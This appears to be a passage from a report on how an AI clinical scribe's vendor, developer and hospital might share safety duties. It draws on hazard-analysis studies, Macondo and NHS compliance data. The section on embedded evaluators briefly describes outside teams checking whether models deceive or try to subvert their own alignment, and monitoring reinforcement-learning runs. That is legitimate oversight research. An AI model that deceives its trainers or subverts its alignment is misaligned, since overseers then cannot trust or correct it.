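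Whoever pays a facilitator may also influence it through the fee. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's payment should not depend on the results, but that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring more work. In other fields, rules commonly treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees.

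A facilitator is independent of the decision if they neither accept the remaining risk nor gain from what the group decides. A consultant who sells software for monitoring AI scribes would not be independent, since any action to monitor the notes could lead to a sale.

These distinctions matter when a firm promises an "independent" facilitator in its procedures. Suppose a chemical company hires a consultant to design a plant, and the consultant's procedures include a promise to appoint an independent chair for the HAZOP. The chair has never worked on the plant, so she is independent of the design. She is also independent of both firms' management if she is a freelancer, but not if she comes from the consultant's other office. In either case, the consultant pays her and decides whether to appoint her again. The chemical company normally decides which risks to accept, so she may be independent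 of that decision. But she influences it through what she allows into the record, and each serious finding could mean an expensive redesign for the consultant.

The same questions can be put to candidates for the scribe's review:

| Candidate | Independent of the design? | Of both managements? | Of the fee? | Of the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer from another of the vendor's products | Yes | No | No | No, because the vendor gains from a sale |
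| The hospital's safety officer | Partly; she may have written the checking procedure | No | No | No, because she signs off the system |
| Freelancer whom the vendor appoints and pays | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Freelancer whom both firms appoint, each paying half | Yes | Yes | Mostly; both firms could hire her again | Yes |

Jointly appointing the facilitator is the cheapest improvement, because it costs no more than having the vendor appoint one. But a vendor that takes part in forty reviews a year still matters more to a freelance facilitator than a hospital that takes part in one, because it can offer her more work. The hospital could ask what share of her income comes from the vendor and reject her if it is high.

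### Does neutrality improve the review?

The argument for paying for a neutral chair has three premises:

1. The vendor and the hospital each gain when the other takes on a costly duty.
2. Each firm therefore keeps back facts that would bring a duty its way.
3. A chair who gains nothing from either answer reduces both problems.

Firms sometimes want to keep duties. A vendor may prefer to run every accuracy test itself so that forty hospitals don't publish forty different figures, and doctors may insist on final approval of a note. But longer appointments cost the hospital money every month, and so does a second model that the vendor has to keep available. For duties like these, the premise about costs is hard to dispute.

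Withholding partly explains why risks stay unknown. The hospital may know that its doctors have two minutes for each draft, and the vendor may know that its software struggles with certain accents, but neither has much reason to volunteer this. The contract terms that Whitty and Foord describe give a client a similar reason to keep quiet about a defect. Reed and colleagues also list ignorance as a reason. A neutral chair can bring out a fact that nobody in the room knows only by asking a question that sends somebody to find it.

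The premise that neutrality helps is the least certain, though there is a plausible reason it might. If the vendor's safety specialist asks how long doctors really spend on a draft, the hospital's safety officer may suspect that he is preparing to blame them and answer with the official timetable. She has less reason to be defensive when an outsider asks, particularly if the outsider has just asked the vendor an equally awkward question.

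Trujillo and colleagues, who wrote as staff of a process-safety consultancy, attribute the quality of a HAZOP to the leader's technical skill and experience with the method. They don't mention neutrality as a cause, and their advice comes from practice, not from comparing reviews with different kinds of leader. Brundage and colleagues point to recurring problems in other industries where companies choose their own auditors. That is relevant to who appoints the facilitator, but outsiders rely on an auditor's verdict without having seen the work, while participants in a review can see the facilitator steering the discussion and object.

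A direct test would have two similar groups review the same product, one led by the vendor's specialist and the other by an outsider, and compare the hazards they found and the duties they assigned to each firm. Without such a result, a hospital on a tight budget could pay for a neutral chair just for the parts of the review where the firms' interests clash most, as they do over the clinician's check.

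### Objections to an outside chair

A facilitator with no ties to the AI industry may not know much about it. When the developer's engineer says that the new model is "equivalent" to the old one, a chair from the chemical industry may not know to ask which tests support that claim. Usually the experts are expected to bring the knowledge and the facilitator the method. This works as long as the experts are willing to question each other, but the only person in the room who understands the model may be the one whose answer needs questioning. In that case, the group could add an independent technical adviser. Brundage and colleagues address a similar shortage of neutral experts in AI auditing by suggesting that recent employees of AI companies could have a narrow technical role in an audit instead of leading it.

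Dependence on repeat business is harder to remove because the field is small. A fixed fee, a disclosed list of clients and a limit on the share of income from one firm all help. Brundage and colleagues concede that the 10% and 15% thresholds may be too strict for auditors of the few leading AI developers. Facilitators of hospital reviews should find such limits easier to meet, since they can work with many hospitals and vendors, and in other industries.

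Confidentiality is a more practical obstacle. The developer may refuse to discuss its test results in front of the vendor, which also buys models from the developer's competitors. A facilitator can listen to each firm separately under a non-disclosure agreement and bring back only what the others need, such as how often the model invents an answer when a transcript has gaps. Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements for auditors, in which only part of the team sees the most sensitive material and does so on the company's premises. In a hazard review, though, the rest of the group can't question evidence it hasn't seen, and the facilitator ends up vouching for a technical claim, which is the expert's job.

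A facilitator also cannot compel anyone to attend, answer or act. Its best available tool is the written record of the review. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors already do. In a review, the facilitator could write "developer declined to supply results on incomplete transcripts", and the group could then assume that the model handles them badly. On that assumption, it would be essential, not just desirable, for the vendor to mark gaps. The hospital has the real power to compel, and that power is greatest before it signs the contract.

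### The AI Airlock workshop of February 2026

On 5 February 2026, the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, held a workshop on two AI health products, one of them a scribe. The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator and companies use real products to explore difficult regulatory questions. The PHG Foundation, a health-policy think tank, co-facilitated the workshop and led the drafting of the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*.

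TORTUS brought its scribe, and Numan, a digital healthcare provider, brought Nu, an AI health coach. They met staff from the MHRA, NHS England and NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, along with clinicians, academics, AI specialists and patient representatives. The report lists no developer of an underlying language model among the participants.

The organisers asked how to tell medical AI from non-medical AI by its wording, how a company can support its stated intended purpose with evidence, and which signs show that a product's use has spread beyond that purpose. They also asked how new functions and integration with other systems change a product's classification, and how well controls work against performance drift and off-label use.

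TORTUS has declared its scribe a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class. The delegates discussed when such a product stops documenting a consultation and starts supporting a diagnosis, which would probably move it to a higher class. For Numan, the question was whether explaining a person's blood test results would turn Nu from a wellness tool into a medical device. The delegates thought this might happen when Nu began to interpret an individual's medical data. They considered "You have this disease" medical advice, but not "You may have this disease", and they thought a disclaimer could not settle the matter. The MHRA says the delegates' opinions are not its policy.

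Some of what they said would be useful in a hazard review. They described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians find the scribe accurate and therefore stop checking its notes. They noted that TORTUS's deeper integration with patient records could make errors more severe, and that an error about allergies may matter more than other errors in a summary. They also noted that even a low error rate can put many patients at risk when a product is widely used. They suggested that the health system and outside clinicians could act as "smoke detectors" for products that have drifted beyond their purpose.

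However, the workshop examined intended purpose and did not assign duties for each hazard. Its suggestions, such as advice to monitor products continuously, are addressed to the MHRA and to manufacturers in general. In a joint safety review, participants would have asked what TORTUS could measure to detect the reliance paradox, how often, and which hospital manager would act on the result. The MHRA had held a workshop on invented content in AI outputs a year earlier, on 28 February 2025. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, participants encouraged "shared responsibility between developers and users", again without saying who should do what.

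The 2025 report mentions no outside facilitator, but the two meetings covered subjects too different for a comparison to show what the PHG Foundation contributed. The 2026 workshop shows that a neutral co-facilitator doesn't make a meeting neutral. Its organiser enforces the rules that apply to TORTUS and might later apply to Nu, which gives both companies a reason to describe their products carefully.

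### Auditors and embedded evaluators

AI auditors already have some of what a facilitator needs, including rules on conflicts of interest and experience handling secrets. But auditors check claims and practices against existing requirements, while participants in a joint review have to work out new duties. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between audits and consulting, so a firm that facilitated the scribe's review should leave the later audit to another firm.

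Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose something closer to facilitation. Their outside assessor works throughout a system's development, aims to improve the system, and interviews everyone from executives to users. A matrix sets out how far each group is involved at each stage. The researchers tried the process on a document-tagging tool at a private firm, interviewing four employees, and on a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, interviewing seven people, including three users. Six outside experts also commented after a ten-minute presentation. The results were encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own method and call the evidence exploratory. The assessor grades the system after interviewing people separately, so the process doesn't require a supplier and customer to meet. The matrix divides work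 by stage of development and would not show who must deal with a missing allergy.

One of Kim and colleagues' four possible grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". A facilitator could use the same grade when a developer refuses to take part in a review, so that the final document does not look complete.

Facilitators might also come from the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit to their companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access", verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models and how the company trains them. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise.

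In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving this access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the access covers six METR employees and excludes users' data, legal material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can demand the removal of information in a few predefined categories but can't stop METR from publishing.

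OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are specific:

- A team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
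- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

None of this work involves the developer's customers. An evaluator who establishes that a model doesn't deceive its trainers has learned nothing about evening approvals at a hospital, and the resulting report covers only the developer and assigns no duties to anyone else.

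The evaluators' independence also varies. Most take no part in the design, but Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, whom it will help debug models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Gyges objects to METR for other reasons, arguing that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time and citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties don't prove bias, but a hospital would want to know about them before accepting a METR employee as a neutral chair.

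Evaluators may get less access than the pledges suggested. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but says the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. A facilitator under such a rule could not privately ask employees who aren't on the list about their safety concerns.

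Embedded evaluators could still help a joint review as witnesses. If the developer won't show the vendor how it tests replacement models, an evaluator who has seen the tests could confirm that they include transcripts with gaps, provided the developer's agreement allows it. Apollo Research has also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and facilitators should ask for the same right in their own contracts. Hospitals that use the same scribe could jointly hire an outside body like the PHG Foundation to chair the review, so that no single vendor or hospital would control its fee.

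## Whether different teams find the same hazards

A review group can assign duties only for the hazards it has found. Its list is repeatable if another competent team, given the same system, would produce much the same list. It is valid if the hazards are real and the ones ranked as frequent or severe prove to be so. It is complete if it omits few hazards. *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* proposes similar measures for the chemical industry, called reliability, validity and coverage.

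Repeatability, validity and completeness all affect how the scribe's group divides its duties. If the list isn't repeatable, the vendor's share depends on who attended, and a vendor that dislikes its share can reasonably ask for another review with other people. If the list isn't valid, the hospital may pay for longer appointments to catch an error the software rarely makes. Incompleteness is the hardest fault to notice, because a hazard that nobody found has no row in the log and so no blank in the owner column. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report from Denmark's Risø laboratory, Taylor asks that analysts at least know which types of hazard they have found and which they haven't investigated.

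### Two teams and the same two antibiotics

The hospital study of two antibiotics mentioned earlier is a direct test of repeatability. Shebl's doctoral thesis, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2010), describes it in full. Fourteen staff from two teaching hospitals in one London trust formed two groups of seven, each with at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. Each group carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor intravenous vancomycin and gentamicin in adult patients.

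Each group met four times for 90 minutes. Shebl and one of her supervisors facilitated both sets of meetings. They gave both groups the same ground rules, scoring scales, and first and last steps of the process. The two hospitals also shared their antibiotic policies. These similarities should have made the groups' results more alike.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the process | 8, with 23 sub-processes | 10, with 29 sub-processes | The same basic steps |
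| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Sum of all risk priority numbers (RPNs) | 3,589 | 11,585 | No shared failure had the same RPN |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |

Two teams can each report 50 failures but list different ones, which only a comparison of the lists will show. The figure of 17 also required some judgement, because one group's entry sometimes corresponded to two or more of the other's.

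Group 2 generally gave higher scores. For a dose given at the wrong time, Group 1's RPN was 100 and Group 2's was 576. The groups' top five failures had none in common, which a general habit of scoring high would not explain. Group 1's highest RPN was 168, and Group 2 scored 34 failures at least that high. If the trust had acted on every failure scoring above 200, Group 1's analysis would have led to no action.

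Shebl suggests that the groups' membership partly explains this. Group 1, which had a laboratory manager, made laboratory analysis a separate step, and Group 2, which had four pharmacists, included two pharmacist reviews in its process. A review of the scribe without anyone who runs the record system would probably cover little of what happens to a note after approval. If two reviews of the scribe shared as few recommendations as the two groups' did, the duties of the vendor and the hospital would depend largely on which review they followed.

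The study covered only one pair of teams and one process, and the researchers could not match the members' experience, so it doesn't show how much two teams typically differ.

### Checking the lists against what went wrong

Shebl and colleagues went on to test the validity of the same two analyses in four ways.

1. **Observation.** A researcher shadowed pharmacists for two weeks, attended ward rounds and spent two days in the laboratories. The main steps she saw matched those that both groups had described.
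2. **Outside opinion.** The researchers asked 56 staff who had not taken part to comment on the results. Only three replied, all of them consultants. One thought that the groups had missed important failures, including failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's weight and age.
3. **Incident reports.** The trust's database held 22 relevant incidents from three years. The groups had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions with the wrong route.
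4. **Arithmetic.** The RPN failed this test, for the reasons given earlier.

The groups' scores also differed from the staff reports in the database. Staff had reported only minor harm or none, but the groups mostly scored the equivalent failures between 5 and 7 for severity. The groups expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected about one a year.

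The groups did not necessarily exaggerate, because incident reports can miss most failures. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which a reporting system detected about 6% of the adverse events found by a review of patients' records, and another in which staff reported 1% of prescribing errors. If staff report one failure in twenty, a failure that happens every month will appear in the database less than once a year on average. The severity scores differ partly because a person who reports an incident knows how it ended, while an FMEA team has to imagine how it might end.

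Incident records are therefore good evidence that a team missed a hazard, but not that it was wrong to include one. The scribe's group can use them and the vendor's support requests to add rows to its worksheet, but not to delete any.

Suokas and Pyy tried a similar check on HAZOP, using industrial accidents, in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank, then judged how well HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified what went wrong. They arrived at a total validity of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. The true figure may well be lower, because the judgement was hypothetical and people who already know how an accident happened can easily believe that a HAZOP would have revealed it.

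Suokas's dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, compared the results of two methods, HAZOP and work safety analysis, with information on actual accidents. Both methods produced a large amount of information useful for preventing accidents, but both had obvious gaps, which Suokas attributes largely to how each method searches for hazards.

Some practitioners have more confidence in HAZOP. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of these studies, says that when the leader, the team and the drawings are all good enough, the accidents that do occur "can be found in the HAZOP report". It blames most missed scenarios on clients who did not agree to a study of start-up and similar operations. Its claim about good studies is hard to test, because a defender of the method can always attribute a missed accident to an unmet condition. *Comparing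 PHA Review Techniques*, a case study from the oil and gas industry, takes the opposite view, citing investigations of incidents and disasters which indicate that review meetings miss some hazards. It also criticises companies for treating the reviews as a formality.

### STPA compared with FMEA and fault trees

A better method might find hazards that these teams missed. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that HAZOP and fault trees rest on incomplete, outdated assumptions about what causes accidents. That is a reason to expect STPA to find more hazards, but showing that it does requires a controlled comparison.

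In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart apply three safety analysis methods to the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used all three methods, each on a different system. They had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. Their task was to list safety requirements, meaning what the software must or must not do for the system to be safe.

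| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA's recall was 36% higher than FMEA's, and the students needed 23% more time for it. The STPA groups used nearly all of the two hours, so some may have run out of time.

The word "recall" is misleading, though, because it normally means the share of all the real items that a search has found. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner instead divided each method's count by the total for all three methods, so the three figures add up to exactly 1. If the groups had listed 44, 33 and 23 requirements for a system that needs 500, the figures would be almost the same. The experiment therefore shows that STPA led beginners to write down more requirements, of somewhat more types, but not how many they missed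 or how many of the extra ones mattered. Each average also comes from only three group reports.

In comparisons from practice, the problem is that the methods count different things. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 published analyses. One study applied both methods to stereotactic radiosurgery, a form of high-precision radiotherapy. The FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while the STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios. The STPA therefore found either fewer problems than the FMEA or more than three times as many, depending on which STPA figure is used. A more useful measure for a joint safety review would be how many worthwhile duties each method leads to that the other does not.

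Hindmarsh and colleagues also list a study in which a team carried out an FMEA twice. The first analysis had 25 high-risk failures, and the second had 20, all of them new. The team defined high-risk failures as the top-ranked 20%, so if it had fixed the original 25 in the meantime, others would have taken their place. The new list may therefore reflect those fixes rather than a lack of repeatability.

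### Estimating what both teams missed

When two teams produce different lists of hazards, reviewers can use the overlap to estimate how many hazards neither team found. Zoologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Team A has found 12 of B's 30 hazards, or 40%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, then A has found about 40% of them all, and its 40 hazards imply a total of 100:

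Estimated total = (A's hazards × B's hazards) / shared hazards = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58 different hazards (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves 42 that neither found.

The calculation assumes that the teams are independent, so that a hazard on A's list is neither more nor less likely than any other to be on B's. In practice, what is obvious to one team is usually obvious to the other, so the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. If any team would find 10 of the 12 shared hazards, A has found 30 of the less obvious hazards and B has found 20, with only two in common. That implies 300 less obvious hazards (30 × 20 / 2) and a total of 310, so the teams would have missed 252 hazards instead of 42. A shared facilitator or diagram can have the same effect, because it draws both teams' attention to the same places.

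The estimate is too high if the teams look in different places. Suppose the vendor's engineers examine only the software and find 40 hazards, the hospital's staff examine only the clinic and find 30, and two appear on both lists. The formula gives 600, even if the scribe has only 80 hazards. To use the method, the scribe's group would have to form two mixed teams, each with people from the vendor and the hospital, and keep them apart until both had finished. That takes twice as many people, so it makes most sense for the part of the system where an undiscovered hazard would do the most harm.

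For Shebl's two groups, the formula gives 147 failures in total (50 × 50 / 17). The groups found 83 between them, so they missed about 64. Since the groups shared facilitators and policies, the true number is probably higher. The incident reports confirm at least one of the gaps, the omitted doses.

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared the risks that two groups found in a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both examined the service on the same day with the same facilitators. One group spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks. The other spent two hours on SWIFT, a form of brainstorming with set prompts, and found 61. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated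 highest had a full match on the SWIFT list.

Potts and colleagues counted partial matches as half and estimated that the service had 190 risks in total, about 80 of which were on neither list. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match. The total falls to about 150 if partial matches count in full and rises to about 260 if they don't count at all.

Both groups also largely missed the risks that arise when patients move between the clinic and other services, such as family doctors. Earlier investigations and interviews had strongly indicated that these were the most serious risks. The groups had worked from a diagram of the tasks under the clinic's control. The overlap calculation can't correct for this, because a hazard outside the diagram has little chance of appearing on either list. The figure of 190 is at best an estimate of the risks inside the diagram.

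A joint review is meant largely to find hazards that pass from one organisation to another, so its diagram has to span those organisations too. For the scribe, the diagram should run from the developer's decision to replace a model through to the colleague who later prescribes from the note. Potts and colleagues also advise teams to record issues that seem out of scope and return to them regularly. In their study, the FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, set the question aside because it did not fit the diagram, and never put it on the list.

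### The value of the discussion

A defender of these methods could accept this evidence but argue that the list of hazards was never the main benefit. Potts and colleagues suggest that making a team more aware of risks may improve safety as much as identifying the hazards does. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, advise against using FMEA's numbers to set priorities, but say that mapping the process as a team seems valuable.

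Everyone in the two antibiotics groups said the FMEA had let them examine the process thoroughly as a team. At the warfarin service, four of the five people in the FMEA group said the workshop had changed their understanding of the risks in their work, but only one of the five in the shorter SWIFT workshop said so.

This could work for the scribe. A doctor who has heard the vendor's engineer explain that the software drops short replies may start repeating patients' answers aloud, even if no worksheet tells her to. But people's own reports of what they learned are weak evidence that patients are safer. The understanding also stays with those who attended. Two clinicians attend the scribe's review, while dozens of others may approve the scribe's notes. Shebl and colleagues add that doctors who rotate between hospitals may have left before anyone makes the changes.

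The reply is therefore a better argument for holding reviews than for worrying less about the quality of the hazard lists they produce. A hospital can't hold the vendor to something that its engineer understood in a meeting two years ago. The three firms need written duties, and those have to be based on a list of hazards.

But if the discussion provides most of the benefit, the firms could get it with less staff time. Dean Franklin and colleagues, quoted in Westgard's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012), put the average healthcare FMEA at eight 90-minute meetings of eight people, or 96 hours of staff time. The scribe's group could leave out the scores and spend its meetings on the shared description of the system and on the hazards.

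Potts and colleagues point out how hard it is to separate the effect of an analysis from everything else that affects safety. A randomised trial could do it. Hospitals about to introduce the same scribe would be suitable, and researchers could assign each of them by lot to one of three arrangements:

- **Full review:** the vendor and the hospital use guide words and keep a hazard log.
- **Discussion only:** the same kinds of people talk about the scribe's risks for the same number of hours, without guide words or a log.
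- **Separate reviews:** each firm examines its own part, as many do now.

After a year, the researchers would ask the vendor's engineers how long doctors have to check a draft, and ask doctors who had not attended what the software tends to leave out. They would also compare a sample of notes with the recordings and count the allergies missing from the notes. Incident reports would be a poor measure, since a good discussion might make staff more willing to report. If the benefit comes from the discussion alone, the discussion-only hospitals should do as well as those with a full review, and both should do better than those with separate reviews. If the written list also helps, the full-review hospitals should do best, particularly where the people who took part have since left.

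## Whether agreed duties are carried out

A written duty protects patients only if somebody performs it. Suppose the scribe's group has found the missing allergy, agreed on the safeguards and signed an interface agreement. A year later, a patient still receives penicillin because of an incomplete note. The firms looking into the case could find any of four failures:

- **Nobody had the duty.** The agreement deals with passwords, outages and staff training, but no entry tells anyone to prevent omitted allergies.
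- **The owner did not perform the duty.** The vendor promised to test every new model on transcripts with unanswered questions, but the tests stopped when the engineer who ran them left.
- **Somebody bypassed the review.** The vendor moved one clinic to a new model as a "trial" before the hospital's safety officer had seen any results.
- **Each party thought the other had acted.** The hospital assumed that the vendor would report bad results, and the vendor assumed that the hospital would ask for them.

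The firms need to tell these failures apart, even though the patient can't, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Chasing the vendor's engineers for overdue tests would not help if the agreement never mentioned allergies. The best evidence on how such failures happen comes from an oil well, the English health service and a search engine.

### Macondo: the hazard that the agreement left out

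On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and the rig sank. BP held the lease and was responsible for the well's design. Transocean owned and operated the rig. The fullest account of how the two firms divided their safety work is *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) by the Chemical Safety Board, an independent American agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents.

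Each firm had its own safety management system. They agreed that Transocean's would govern drilling on the rig, and that a bridging document would add whatever BP wanted to supplement it. This was a reasonable plan, since, as a Transocean manager later testified, one vessel cannot run two systems at once. The document they produced was five pages long, and senior managers from both firms signed it. According to the Chemical Safety Board, its central table covered six subjects:

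- fall protection
- personal protective equipment
- travel
- general safe work practices
- incident reporting
- diving operations

The Chemical Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Offshore Safety Performance Indicators* (2012), classed all six as personal safety, which concerns injuries to individual workers from things like slips and dropped objects. The final report put only five in that class, because the sixth, incident reporting, can also cover process safety, the prevention of rare accidents that can destroy an installation. Nothing in the document dealt with preventing a blowout, the uncontrolled release of oil and gas that sank the rig.

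The negative pressure test is an example of what the firms could have settled. The crew was about to leave the well until another facility could come to produce the oil. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep the oil and gas in, and heavy drilling mud also pressed down on them. Before the crew removed the mud, somebody had to check whether the cement would hold without it. In a negative pressure test, the crew removes some of the mud and closes a large valve assembly on the seabed, so the bottom of the well no longer carries the weight of the fluid above. If fluid then flows or pressure builds up, the seal is leaking.

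The written plan that BP sent the crew on 16 April did not mention this test. Written instructions for it arrived through a third company on the afternoon of the accident. According to the preliminary findings, nobody had defined what would count as success, and the crew ran the test several times in different ways. People from both firms then accepted an unsupported explanation for the readings and concluded that the cement was sound. The crew removed the mud, and oil and gas flowed up the well for almost an hour before anyone noticed.

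A bridging document that covered the test would have had to answer questions like these:

- Who writes the procedure, and how long before the test does the crew receive it?
- Which readings mean that the seal has failed?
- Who decides what to do if two readings disagree?
- Whose approval does the crew need before it removes the mud?
- What must the firms reassess if BP changes the plan? (It changed at least five times in the final week, without a formal risk assessment.)

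BP and Transocean both knew that wells can blow out, but the preliminary findings describe separate assessments with a gap between them. BP's assessment of major accidents in the Gulf covered the facilities it owned but not the rigs it leased. Transocean's assessment rated a blowout as severe but unlikely, and relied largely on procedures, training and manually operated equipment. Of the 27 recommendations in Transocean's assessment, 23 concerned things like warning signs, protective equipment and storage lockers.

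In May 2008, a presentation to BP's drilling managers in the Gulf proposed something close to a joint safety review. BP and its contractors would go through the causes of major accidents together, look for missing safeguards, and fill in a matrix showing which firm would manage each safeguard. The Chemical Safety Board found little evidence that BP pursued this, and no document showing that the two firms had divided up the safeguards at Macondo. In September 2009 the firms amended their contract to add hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) and the assessment of major hazards to its minimum conditions, due to apply from 18 September 2010, five months after the explosion.

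None of this proves that a better document would have prevented the accident, since the firms also neglected duties they already had. Transocean did not enforce its policy of giving drillers written standing instructions, which could have drawn attention to how little was holding the well back. On 8 March the same well had started to flow, and the crew took more than half an hour to respond. BP's own rules required a report in its incident system, but nobody filed one, and a BP site leader later said he hadn't known about the requirement. A sixth page on blowouts might also have gone unread, since a team commissioned by BP had reported in February 2010 that most of the company's bridging documents with contractors were outdated or poorly understood.

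An omission from the agreement is harder to catch than a neglected duty. An auditor who checked the rig against the bridging document could have found every harness in place and had no reason to ask about the pressure test, which the document omitted. When BP audited the rig in 2007, almost all of its recommendations concerned matters such as waste handling and scaffolding.

The companies responded to the preliminary findings in July 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill*. BP said that it "alone stepped up" after the accident and had taken concrete steps to improve safety and risk management worldwide. Transocean said it was "gratified" that the Board had recognised its commitment to personal safety, and that it would review the industry's recommendations on process safety. Neither statement, as quoted, addressed the bridging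 document. Transocean had also disputed the Board's authority to investigate and did not fully answer its demands for documents and interviews until a federal court ordered it to, an order that an appeal court upheld in 2014. The 2016 report could therefore use evidence that was not available for the 2012 findings.

Other companies had problems similar to BP and Transocean's. After the accident, North Sea regulators carried out eleven audits of rigs in five countries. They found that bridging documents varied in quality and that the people they affected had not checked them well enough. Some clients did not audit their contractor's safety management at all, and others looked only at the equipment.

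### The English health service: clear duties and missing files

In England, the paired standards for suppliers and hospitals already set out the duties of each, so the health service is a fair test of whether assigning duties clearly is enough to get them carried out.

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom-of-information requests in February and March 2025 to 239 NHS organisations, made up of hospital and other provider trusts, ambulance trusts, and the boards that plan local care. They asked how many digital products each organisation used, and for how many of them it held a safety case report from the supplier, one of its own, or both.

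Of the 204 organisations that replied, 178 said how many products they had, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A product that fifty hospitals use counts as fifty deployments, because each hospital has to assess its own use of it. Among the 147 organisations that could say which files they held, the median organisation had both files for 25.6% of its products.

The combined figures look worse:

| Safety case reports on file | Share of deployments | Deployments with data |
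|---|---|---|
| Supplier's and NHS organisation's | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Supplier's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| NHS organisation's only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question. The combined share with both files, 17.3%, is lower than the median because organisations with many products tended to have files for a smaller proportion of them. A hospital with three hundred systems lowers the combined share much more than a planning board with three.

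Thirteen organisations had both files for every product they used. Oskrochi and colleagues take this as proof that full compliance is possible, which is true for small collections. Eight of the thirteen were planning boards, which typically use about three products, and the largest fully compliant trust had 50. Sixteen organisations reported no safety assessments.

A product may have been assessed even if its file is missing. Some organisations had no central register of their clinical systems, or could not retrieve the information within the legal time limit for such requests. But whether someone assessed the product would matter little to the scribe's group if the hospital couldn't find the vendor's safety case, because the hospital needs it to check whether its clinics meet the vendor's assumptions of use.

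The study has other limits, which don't all bias its results in the same direction. The organisations reported on themselves and interpreted the question differently. One trust counted 3 products, another counted 1,115, and one organisation counted only its "five core" patient record systems. An organisation that leaves out most of its software can look more compliant than it is. The researchers did not judge the quality of the files, and they know of safety cases that hospitals had copied from elsewhere or barely adapted from a template. The study also excluded family doctors and social care, and did not measure harm to patients. Two of the four researchers have a commercial interest in the subject, as Oskrochi sells clinical-safety services and Keith Grimes owns a consultancy that does. This is more of a concern for their recommendations than for their figures, because the counts come from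 the NHS organisations. The researchers also describe compliance as a legal requirement, but the current duty is to "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker.

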